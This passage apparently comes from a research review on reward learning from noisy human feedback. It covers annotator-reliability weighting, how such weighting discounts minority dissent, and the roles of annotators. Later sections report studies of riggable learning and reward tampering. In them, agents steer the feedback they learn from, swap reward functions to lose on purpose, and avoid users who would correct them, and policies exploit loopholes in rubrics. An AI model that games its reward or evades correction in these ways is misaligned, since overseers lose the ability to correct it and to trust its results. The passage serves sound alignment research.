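| PIQA | 2 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| ARC | 4 | 9.5 | 0.96 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 28 | 0.98 |

On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a weight of 0.28 implies the annotator is right at most 64% of the time (0.28 + 0.72 / 2). Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that reliability is hard to estimate when there are only two possible answers, because a random guess looks a lot like a real answer.

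The table suggests a second explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. The weight rises with the number of passes the model made through the data. A model that has seen an annotator's labels many times can memorise them. It then agrees with that annotator more often, which raises the weight. On ARC, training for ten times as long raised the weight from 0.58 to 1.00, although the annotator was still wrong one time in ten. The five datasets also differ in other ways, so they can't establish this explanation, but one would expect the loop to behave this way in a model large enough to memorise its data.

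PIQA is also the dataset where REALM's success is most surprising. Each question has two possible answers, so an annotator who is right only 10% of the time effectively gives reversed labels, and two such annotators outnumbered one reliable one. Ordinary training taught the largest model the wrong answers, and its accuracy fell to 26%. With REALM, the model reached 76%, close to the 78% it would have reached with correct labels. The model probably knew enough about the physical world to agree with the reliable annotator from the start.

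Methods that estimate reliability from the labels alone don't have this advantage. The researchers had all three annotators label every PIQA question and applied Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates each annotator's error rates and uses them to infer the correct labels. A medium-sized model trained on the inferred labels scored 35%, compared with 65% for REALM, because the unreliable majority had skewed those labels towards the wrong consensus.

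But prior knowledge can't always prevent these errors. With one reliable annotator and nine reversed ones, REALM's accuracy on PIQA fell to 43.6%, which is worse than chance. With only two reversed annotators, it fell to about 41% if the weights adapted too slowly, because the model learned the wrong answers before it could discount the annotators who gave them.

It is unclear how much this would help a reward learner. A pretrained model may well be able to identify which of two household tricks works, but that doesn't settle whether people should get flattering answers. *RE-PO* (2025), which learns annotators' reliability while training a chatbot on their preferences, similarly warns that its method may become confident in the wrong labels if the initial model is badly misaligned.

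### What the convergence proofs leave open

Several of these methods come with proofs, but the proofs don't rule out the loop. Shejole and colleagues prove that every round of BoRaEM raises the likelihood and that the process settles at a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. In the five-annotator example, both r and −r are stationary points, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle on the right reward.

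Part of the proof also requires all rewards to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Since β is at most 1, even the best worker would then choose the best item over the worst only 55% of the time. The working version of BoRaEM rescales the rewards to a much larger range, so this part of the proof doesn't cover it.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, once the size of the weights is fixed, unlimited votes determine the reward and the weights up to a constant and an overall sign. They state that the sign depends on how training starts and on who is in the majority. Their theorem also assumes that annotators judge some of the same pairs, but annotators in the control tasks did not.

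*RE-PO* has the strongest guarantee. Under idealised assumptions and with unlimited data, its estimates of annotator reliability converge to the true values from any starting point. But votes alone can't distinguish a reward from its reverse, so a theorem like this can hold only if its assumptions already determine which of the two is correct. A designer can rely on the guarantee only to the extent that there is evidence for those assumptions.

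### Judging annotators by something other than the reward

Chen and colleagues recommended starting every annotator at full quality when most annotators are good. Otherwise, they suggested measuring each annotator on a few anchor comparisons with known answers. The learner's reward plays no part in these scores, so they break the loop in which learned weights confirm their own errors.

Chen and colleagues add that a designer without an expert could create such comparisons from the votes, using pairs that more than ten annotators judged and at least 90% agreed on. This works well if errors are independent. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least 10 out of 11 pick the same wrong answer is about one in a million. But if most annotators like flattery, the pairs with the most agreement may be those where the flattering answer won, and careful annotators would fail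 the test.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by their consistency. The designer asks people the same question at a later date, in different words or with the answers in a different order, and gives less weight to those whose choices change. The current reward doesn't affect these weights either, so an early mistake in the reward can't spread to them. The method should catch people who click at random or always pick the first answer, but it would give a high weight to someone who consistently prefers flattery.

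## When does a learned noise model treat real disagreement as error?

A learned noise model treats real disagreement as error when the people who disagree are a minority and the data don't show whether they would give the same answer again. Discounting their labels improves the fit whether they misclicked or meant their answers. The risk is greatest with methods that give every comparison its own weight, because they can discount any label that the current reward fails to predict, without checking it against the annotator's other answers.

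### A weight for every label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, add such weights to DPO, the method that trains a chatbot directly on votes. Each comparison gets a weight w between 0 and 1. If the current reward gives the recorded vote a probability of p, the feedback model becomes

P(recorded vote) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

This is the Crowd-BT formula with one weight per vote instead of one per annotator, so a vote counts in full at w = 1, has no effect at w = 0.5 and is reversed at w = 0.

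The learner can then explain any set of votes with any reward, as it could when Xing gave each pair its own attention level and default. It only has to set w to 0 for the votes that the reward contradicts and to 1 for the rest. Statisticians call such a model saturated, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is. The assumption that most labels are sound identifies the preferences, and it enters the method in two ways. A penalty on weights below 1 favors rewards that require fewer reversals. Training also starts from an ordinary DPO fit with every weight at 1, which puts the learner near the reward that most votes support.

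The penalty therefore favours the reward that contradicts the fewest labels. This is a good way to find errors if they are rare and scattered, but it also favours a majority over any minority that disagrees with it.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 19,852 comparisons, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. The learner lowered a comparison's weight when the reward contradicted its label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. By their formula, a contradiction of one standard deviation gives a weight of 0.91 after the first pass, and a contradiction of two gives 0.66. A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a baseline trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. With 30% of labels reversed, it preferred the ordinary DPO model's answers to the baseline's 34.5% of the time and the weighted model's 55.1% of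 the time. Even with no labels reversed, it preferred the weighted model's answers 52.8% of the time.

The weights were much worse at locating the reversed labels. They flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others. When the researchers reversed a tenth of the labels, only 26% of the total discount fell on those labels, and the rest fell on labels nobody had altered. Some of these may have been mistakes in the original data and others sincere disagreement, but the experiment can't separate the two. It also can't measure harm to dissenters, because random reversals don't represent anyone's views.

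One vote contains too little information to show reliably whether its label was reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that even a learner that knew the true reward would often misjudge this. If the label is equally likely beforehand to be reversed or not, the learner's error rate is 1 / (1 + e^gap), which is 27% for a reward gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three. Finding every reversed label among 19,852 would take gaps of roughly ten points, at which a Bradley–Terry annotator errs about once in 20,000 votes.

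The method is also vulnerable when the reversed labels depend on some feature of the answers, because the initial DPO fit can then point in the wrong direction and the weighted version stays near it. A minority with a consistent taste produces such reversals. In simulations with this kind of reversal, the angle between the learned and true reward directions was 0.566 radians, compared with 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.153 with correct labels.

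### Why one label per pair hides a minority

Suppose a user writes about a death in the family, and the chatbot can give a warm answer A or a plain answer B. Annotators choose A 80% of the time. Here are three possible explanations:

- Everyone prefers A, but one vote in five is a slip.
- 80% of people always prefer A, and 20% always prefer B.
- 60% of people always prefer A, and 40% have no preference but click at random because the form requires a choice.

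| Explanation | Votes for A | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | "No preference", if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Stable minority | 80% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced choice | 80% | 32% | 20% | 40% |

With one anonymous label per annotator, the three explanations can't be told apart, however many annotators there are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in general in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Anonymous forced choices show which answer people favour overall, but not how much of the disagreement is persistent. Asking the same annotator twice shows the persistent part, because it determines the gap between the third and fourth columns. Letting annotators abstain shows how many had no preference.

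This matters because the three cases call for different responses. A designer might average out slips, personalise the chatbot for a stable minority, and have the chatbot ask the user for more information when people have no clear preference. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, a rule given only anonymous votes chose among these responses little better than chance. A rule given repeated votes and abstentions chose reliably, but it used 512 ordinary labels per comparison plus the additional ones. Preference datasets typically have at most a handful per comparison, so a designer would have to pool evidence across many comparisons.

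Repeating the question has limits, too. The proof assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent given their views, but an annotator who remembers their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. Persistent disagreement also may not reflect different values, since an annotator who misread the instructions may misread them the same way next time.

Discounting dissent also makes the majority's preference look stronger. In the example, ordinary Bradley–Terry infers a reward gap of 1.39. If the learner lowers the weight of every vote for B to 0.9 and keeps the votes for A at 1, the best-fitting gap rises to 2.20. Below a weight of about 0.83, no finite gap fits best, and the gap keeps growing unless something outside the likelihood, such as a limit on training time, stops it. Inflating the gap is a mistake even if the votes for B are slips, because a Bradley–Terry model with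 a gap of 1.39 already predicts that one vote in five will go to B, so the weights account for the same noise a second time.

### Using annotators' identities

Knowing which annotator gave each answer can partly replace repeating questions. If the annotators who chose the plain answer also choose plain answers to other questions, their choices are unlikely to be random slips.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) apply this idea to groups of annotators in *NUTMEG*. Their model assumes that each group has one true label for each item and that each annotator either gives the group's label or answers carelessly. It estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' carelessness together. They simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed about more items, standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's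 labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of the annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes one true label for everybody. A designer using MACE might therefore mistake careful annotators who disagree for careless ones.

Small groups need much more data. With five labels per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group that made up 10%, it needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy.

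The designer also has to choose the right groups. Grouping annotators by age, gender, race or education helped a classifier predict each group's ratings on real politeness data, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that most of the disagreement about offensiveness came from individual readings of sarcasm or vulgar language, which don't follow demographic lines.

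### Three methods that discount dissent

Some methods are designed to suppress minority labels. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce Adaptive-DPO, a method of this kind for training image generators. They divide minority labels into annotators' errors and "valid but niche preferences", and give an example in which 18 of 25 people preferred one picture and seven preferred the other. Their method discounts both kinds in the same way. It lowers a label's weight if several versions of the generator, saved during training, contradict the label or vary widely in how strongly they support it.

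Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of 959,000 preferences between images. On ImageReward, an automatic score of how much people would like an image, ordinary DPO reached 0.16 and Adaptive-DPO reached 0.43. The other three measures were also automatic scores of general preference or beauty. These scores are good evidence that the images improved by majority standards, but they can't show whether the minority would like them, since an image the minority would dislike can still score well. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people with niche tastes to judge the results.

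Reliability-aware optimisation is gentler. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* not only estimates a true preference for each comparison but also reduces the weight of comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree:

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(s / λ)), where s = 1 − entropy of the reliability-weighted vote

Entropy here measures how evenly the vote is split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for a tie. λ controls how much the weights differ. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote gets 0.64 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. A contested comparison still trains the chatbot towards one side, but less strongly.

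The method also removes comparisons that it infers to be ties. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, it classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for simple averaging. Adding the method to DPO raised Llama-3's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, though Qwen2.5's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The researchers had no annotator identities for a second dataset, HelpSteer2, so they used each label's position in the list instead. They report no results for separate groups of annotators. If the dropped comparisons were ones that divided people, the chatbot's behaviour on divisive questions depends on what it learned from less divisive ones.

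The third method is meant to serve minorities, but it also gives less weight to some of their labels. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, on the PRISM data. They remove labels that agree with an existing "global" reward model, because these contain little that is specific to the country. The more strongly the global model disagrees with a remaining label, the less weight that label gets. If the global model prefers the rejected answer by one point, the label's weight is e^(−1), or 0.37, and if by three points, it is 0.05. They reason that the stronger the global consensus against a label, the more likely the label is to be noise or an extreme view.

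This study does report accuracy on the labels that the method discounts. The figures below are averages over the seven countries, using the smaller of the two reward models tested:

| Training | Accuracy on all the country's labels | Accuracy on labels that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
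| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone made the country models worse at predicting what sets the country apart. Weighting combined with filtering made them better at this than models trained the ordinary way, but the tuned version, which had the best overall accuracy, lost most of that gain. A designer who looked only at the first column would miss this trade-off.

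Oh and colleagues instead treat a very high score in the second column as a sign that a model may have become biased, and they don't treat a low score as a sign of harm. They have a point, since some of these labels must be mistakes that even a perfect model would miss. But the global model gets every one of these labels wrong by construction, so a fall from 27.4% to 18.2% means that weighting moved the country models back towards it. Whether this removed errors or cultural differences depends on why people gave those labels, which the experiment didn't test.

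### Noise or signal?

Researchers who label data have argued for years about whether disagreement is error. The traditional view is that each item has one correct label, which disagreement obscures. As *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that people continue to disagree about whether one sentence implies another even as researchers collect more ratings. The perspectivist movement goes further and recommends preserving annotators' different opinions instead of merging them into one label.

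Some of the best evidence against the error explanation comes from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classified social media posts and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive". Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. Given this overlap, it seems unlikely that they were careless, but they may still have understood the two categories differently, which clearer instructions could fix.

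Treating all disagreement as meaningful, however, would preserve every misclick. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether disagreement is error depends on the task. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, someone who disagrees has probably miscounted. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so researchers should expect a range of answers. Many tasks fall in between. Even the most subjective tasks contain some noise, so Kraus and Kroll recommend reducing it beforehand with clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions, and keeping the disagreement that remains.

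Making agreement the goal can produce bad labels. A research team classifying television programmes by violence wrote detailed rules and achieved high agreement between annotators, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept. A learned noise model could make a similar mistake, since it also rewards labels for being predictable.

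Kraus and Kroll's scale is difficult to apply to chatbot feedback, however, because one vote between two answers may depend on a factual error, tone and a political judgement. The vote is then partly objective and partly subjective, but a single weight has to apply to both parts.

### What is the annotator's role?

Whether a designer may discount a sincere label also depends on why the designer asked for it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators.

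In the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote in their 2022 paper that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for annotation jobs if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under the extension model, a designer can overrule any label, and discounting one that departs from the designers' intentions is just quality control. The noise model still needs a way to identify those labels, though, because the designers' intentions may differ from the majority's votes.

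In the *evidence* model, annotators help to establish something the designers don't know. If it is a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, discounting unreliable labels is sensible. But annotators may also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats swear words from a song. The spread of opinion is then part of what the designers want to measure, so a noise model that discounts a 20% minority gives the wrong answer, as a pollster would by throwing out the smaller party's replies. The noise model can still discount accidental mislabels if it can recognise them.

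In the *authority* model, annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Discounting a label therefore takes away part of someone's vote, and a designer has to justify it on grounds of fairness, not accuracy. One possible justification is that the annotator didn't mean to give that label, which a different answer when asked again would support. A designer can't justify discounting a label because it contradicts the current reward, since the vote was supposed to help determine the reward.

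A designer could reply that majority rule is also a legitimate way to settle disagreements. Coyne accepts it as a starting point, but notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they have other chances to be in the majority. Learned weights can remove those chances if each annotator keeps the same weight from one question to the next. Methods that learn whom to trust from agreement with the reward work this way, so people who lose on one divisive question also lose influence on the next.

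The authority model probably applies to few current systems. Coyne argues that an individual annotator has no such authority, and that a group has it only if the group is a random or representative sample and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. Most companies could therefore say that they never gave annotators this authority. But then they can't claim that their chatbot's values are legitimate because a broad public chose them. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution, and warns that it lets developers appear to share responsibility that they have kept.

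Coyne recommends collecting feedback on different qualities separately, with a suitable model for each. If a designer asks about accuracy and offensiveness in separate questions, they can use a noise model to discount outlying answers about accuracy but keep the full range of answers about offensiveness. A single overall vote doesn't allow this because it combines the two judgments.

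## What changes when the learner earns reward under its own interpretation?

A learner that earns reward under its own interpretation can sometimes score more by changing the interpretation than by doing what people want. Theoretical work explains when this incentive exists, and simple agents act on it in simulation. There is less evidence from language models. These models inflate their own grades when the grades are their reward, but no study found so far isolates the same effect on how a learner interprets human feedback.

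### An unlikely interpretation that pays well

An agent that maximises expected reward can end up acting on an interpretation of people's feedback that it considers probably false, even if it can't influence its own beliefs. Suppose it assigns 20% probability to an interpretation under which it could earn a reward of 10, and 80% to another under which it could earn 1. It can serve only one of them, and earns nothing if the other is true. Serving the unlikely interpretation has an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, while serving the likely one has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent will serve the unlikely one.

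The probabilities stay at 20% and 80%, so this is not yet a self-serving interpretation. It may even be the right decision, just as a doctor may be right to treat a patient for a dangerous infection that is only 20% likely. But the comparison makes sense only if the 10 and the 1 are in the same units, and feedback often doesn't determine the scale of a reward. A designer could rescale both rewards so that the agent can earn at most 1 under each. The expected rewards are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent acts on the likely interpretation. However, this rescaling makes a trivial preference count as much as a vital one.

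Suppose the agent's actions can now change the probabilities, and its score depends on the probabilities it ends up with. It can ask people a leading question that raises the probability of the first interpretation from 20% to 95%, whatever they really want, but asking subtracts 0.1 from its score. With the original rewards, asking raises its expected score from 2.0 to 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.4. With the rescaled rewards, asking raises it from 0.8 to 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85. Rescaling makes the gain much smaller, but the agent still asks the leading question.

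This can't happen when the evidence is unbiased. If a question reveals the truth, the agent should expect to become certain of the first interpretation 20% of the time and of the second 80% of the time, so its probability for the first stays at 20% on average.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues build their theory on this difference. They call everything the agent does and observes a history, h. Once the history is complete, the learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h). The agent chooses its policy to maximise

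Σ P(h | policy) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent's actions affect this total in two ways, because the history determines both how much each reward function pays and how much each one counts.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities. It is *unriggable* if that average is the same for every policy. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger condition. Facts about the environment μ determine how probable each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about μ:

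P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over environments μ

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Becoming a banker earns 10 if that is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns only 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Kind of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
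|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both give the same answer |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is 50% either way, but the choice decides the career if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

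All three rows use the same update rule, which is to believe whichever parent was asked. Whether a process is riggable also depends on what the agent can bring about, so a designer can't tell from the rule alone.

An unriggable process can still have very bad results. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black in chess, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the probability that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it swaps. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Both rewards already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling them to that range would change nothing.

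A learner with a riggable process can also choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child still asks her, because that leads to 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker, while asking the father leads to only 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward function, and that every riggable process would lead to such a loss after some relabelling of its reward functions.

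If enough environments are possible, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. Processes with the same expected reward function have the same best policy, so the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process would also lead the agent to swap. The reward therefore has to depend on the right facts, not just on facts outside the agent's control.

### Paying for a known answer

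Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a small grid world and trained agents on it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Money lies one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its career, and until then each career has a probability of 50%.

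The researchers compared this standard agent with one whose correct career is whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent visits her. They used the same rule to calculate the true scores:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
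| Both "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Visits the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either equally likely | Visits the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent can predict the mother's answer, but the answer counts only if it appears in the agent's history, so the agent takes four extra turns to hear it. In the second row, asking would make "doctor" the correct career and limit the agent's score to 0.7. The agent asks nobody, so it still counts half of the banker's reward and scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Since the right career is doctor, its true score is −0.1, the penalty for one turn.

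Rescaling the rewards so that the money and the stethoscope are each worth 1 would fix part of this. The agent in the second row would score 0.4 by not asking and 0.7 by asking the father, so it would ask. But the agent in the first row would score 0.7 by asking the father and 0.5 by asking the mother, so it would become a doctor instead of a banker because the father is closer.

The researchers defined the mother as right in these experiments, and the comparison agent follows the same rule, so its better scores are no evidence that deferring to the mother is a good way to choose a career. The standard agent's behaviour is still informative, because it came from ordinary training and a reasonable-looking rule for learning from advice.

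### The reward people would have chosen

The comparison agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence what was written. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but doing so gives it no information about what people would have written.

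In general, the designer chooses a fixed default policy, such as staying switched off or going straight to the mother. For each possible environment, the agent works out what the learning process would have concluded under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h), summing over histories h

Nothing the agent actually does appears on the right-hand side, so any learning process becomes uninfluenceable.

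Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may ignore a real correction whenever people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the default policy for a chatbot is to stay silent, but the real chatbot flatters its users, and the company notices and writes a rule against flattery. If the chatbot had stayed silent, nobody would have seen any flattery or written the rule, so the rule isn't part of the reward the chatbot is supposed to maximise. People often find out what they object to by seeing it, so a default that prevents the agent from influencing them may also prevent them from finding out.

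Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans as if its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to prevent a change, so engineers can replace the process if it causes trouble. But it also doesn't prepare for a change, and may leave itself unable to achieve its new goal.

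### Feedback tampering as a causal path

*Feedback tampering* occurs when an agent influences the feedback used to train or update its reward function. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, to study when an agent has an incentive to do this. An agent can gain reward by influencing something, and so have an incentive to influence it, only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Even with such a path, the incentive may not exist.

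In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the programmed reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent walks past, and some tiles also let the agent change it directly. A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, including reward from later versions of the function. Its best policy is to switch on rewards for both objects and then collect both.

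One solution is to have the agent judge future events by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by tampering with later versions of that function. However, an agent that foresees its own future behaviour will avoid the user, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. An agent that ignores how corrections would change its behaviour neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles.

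The other solution is to treat the user's true reward function as a fixed, hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. Feedback then affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. That incentive can also cause harm, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates people.

The second solution relies on the feedback model. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback depends on it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify that relationship. The designer could probably leave β open and keep the process uninfluenceable by treating β as another hidden fact and setting its probabilities beforehand. The process would become influenceable if training adjusted β to raise the agent's score.

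A badly specified feedback model can mislead even an agent that has no incentive to tamper. For example, the usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe feedback from a person the agent has manipulated, even by accident.

### A cooperative agent that misreads people

Some researchers hoped that agents would be safe if they used people's actions as evidence about a shared goal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a counterexample. An agent and a person move between two places, pictured here as rooms. The agent can go to either room, or let the person's action influence where they go. The person prefers the first room. But in the second room, the agent misperceives every attempt the person makes to leave as an attempt to stay.

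The person's attempts to leave succeed half the time. The agent can conclude either that its own perception is faulty and the person wants to leave, or that the person wants to stay but manages it only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. The agent considers faulty perception less likely, so it concludes that the person likes the second room. It then stays there for good, which is the worst it can do given what the person wants.

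The agent chose this interpretation because of its prior assumption about perception, not because it yielded high reward. But pursuing reward under the interpretation keeps the agent in the one place where its perception fails. Nothing the person does in the first room shows which room they prefer, so the agent never corrects its mistake.

The paper's remedy is to let the agent learn about each situation from other places, such as a careful human evaluation in the laboratory. If at most q places distort its observations, reports from more than 2q places are enough, because the accurate ones always form a majority. With one distorting place, reports from three places are enough.

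### Choosing which annotator to ask

A learner that chooses its own annotators is a practical counterpart of the child's choice between parents. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that learns and earns reward at the same time. At each step, the agent either takes an action, whose reward it can't see, or asks a teacher which of two items is better. Each teacher has a known β and price.

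In the main example, a system recommends AI conferences to a student and can ask three professors, with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50, which types of paper are more relevant. The system has to learn the size of the differences as well as the ranking, because one conference is best if papers on applications are worth 8 and another is best if they are worth 6, although applications rank first in both cases. Since errors carry information about size, a fallible professor can sometimes be more useful than a nearly perfect one. In tests on 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs each, an agent that planned when and whom to ask earned more than agents that gathered feedback for a fixed period, and more than a version that couldn't choose its professor.

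The agent's objective gives it no incentive to steer the feedback. In this model, the relevance of each type of paper is a fixed fact, which the professors judge with different accuracy. The agent's reward depends on that fact and not on its current estimate, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, and asking a question changes only what the agent knows. The agent may skip a question because asking isn't worth the effort, but it has no reason to avoid an unwelcome answer. If theory papers turn out to be the relevant ones, they were relevant all along, and the agent was losing reward by recommending others.

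*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) avoids the problem more simply, because its agent earns no reward while learning. The agent picks the most informative teacher to reach the correct reward model quickly.

An agent can influence the outcome even when it has no incentive to. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share the same values and leave disagreement about values as an open problem. If the professors really disagree about what the student should read, the recommendations will depend on which professors the system consults, and it may choose a professor mainly because they cost less to consult.

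The incentive would return if a designer defined the right reward as whatever the learner's chosen annotators say. If a confident tone is easier to produce than correct answers, the learner would then earn more reward by asking annotators who like confidence than by asking annotators who want correct answers.

### Rubrics that change during training

Some developers train chatbots with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. One model writes the rubric, a judge model scores answers against it, and the scores become the chatbot's reward. In several recent systems, the rubric writer keeps learning while the chatbot trains, so the criteria change while the chatbot is earning reward under them. These are the large-scale systems most similar to a learner that revises its own interpretation, although they interpret a task rather than a person's votes.

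The direction of change depends on what the rubric writer is rewarded for. In *EvoLM* (2026), the policy learns for a number of steps while the writer stays fixed. Then the writer learns from pairs of the policy's answers to produce criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. The judge stays fixed throughout. This objective works against leniency because a rubric that every answer passes can't separate better answers from worse ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the criteria went from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48".

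Other systems have developed in the same direction. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that criteria became more concrete over training, in an analysis covering mathematics, emotional support, scientific explanation and constrained writing. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, describes its evolving rubrics as specific and adaptive. The reason, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), is that as the policy's answers become similar in quality, training makes progress only if the evaluator can still tell them apart.

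More specific criteria aren't necessarily better. If the correct answer is 124, a criterion that requires 144 rewards a mistake more reliably than a vague one would. A rubric writer could also distinguish answers by an irrelevant feature. *EvoRubrics* (2026) guards against this by giving the writer extra reward for staying close to rubrics prepared beforehand, so that it doesn't drift towards "arbitrary or overly idiosyncratic criteria". *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that rubrics updated during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown. The policy can therefore earn reward through a loophole until a new criterion covers it.

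The changes in these systems run towards stricter criteria, and no measured drift towards lenient ones has turned up. One reason may be that few researchers measure it. The survey proposes to track how far the meaning of a criterion has moved by comparing the scores it produces at step t with those it produced at the start:

drift = 1 − correlation(scores at step t, scores at the start)

According to the survey, nobody has yet validated this measure. It also does not detect leniency that raises every score equally, because correlation ignores a uniform increase. If three answers first score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and later score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the measured drift is zero even though every answer has gained 0.3. A designer looking for leniency would also need to track the average score of a fixed set of answers.

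### Degenerate solutions without any reward

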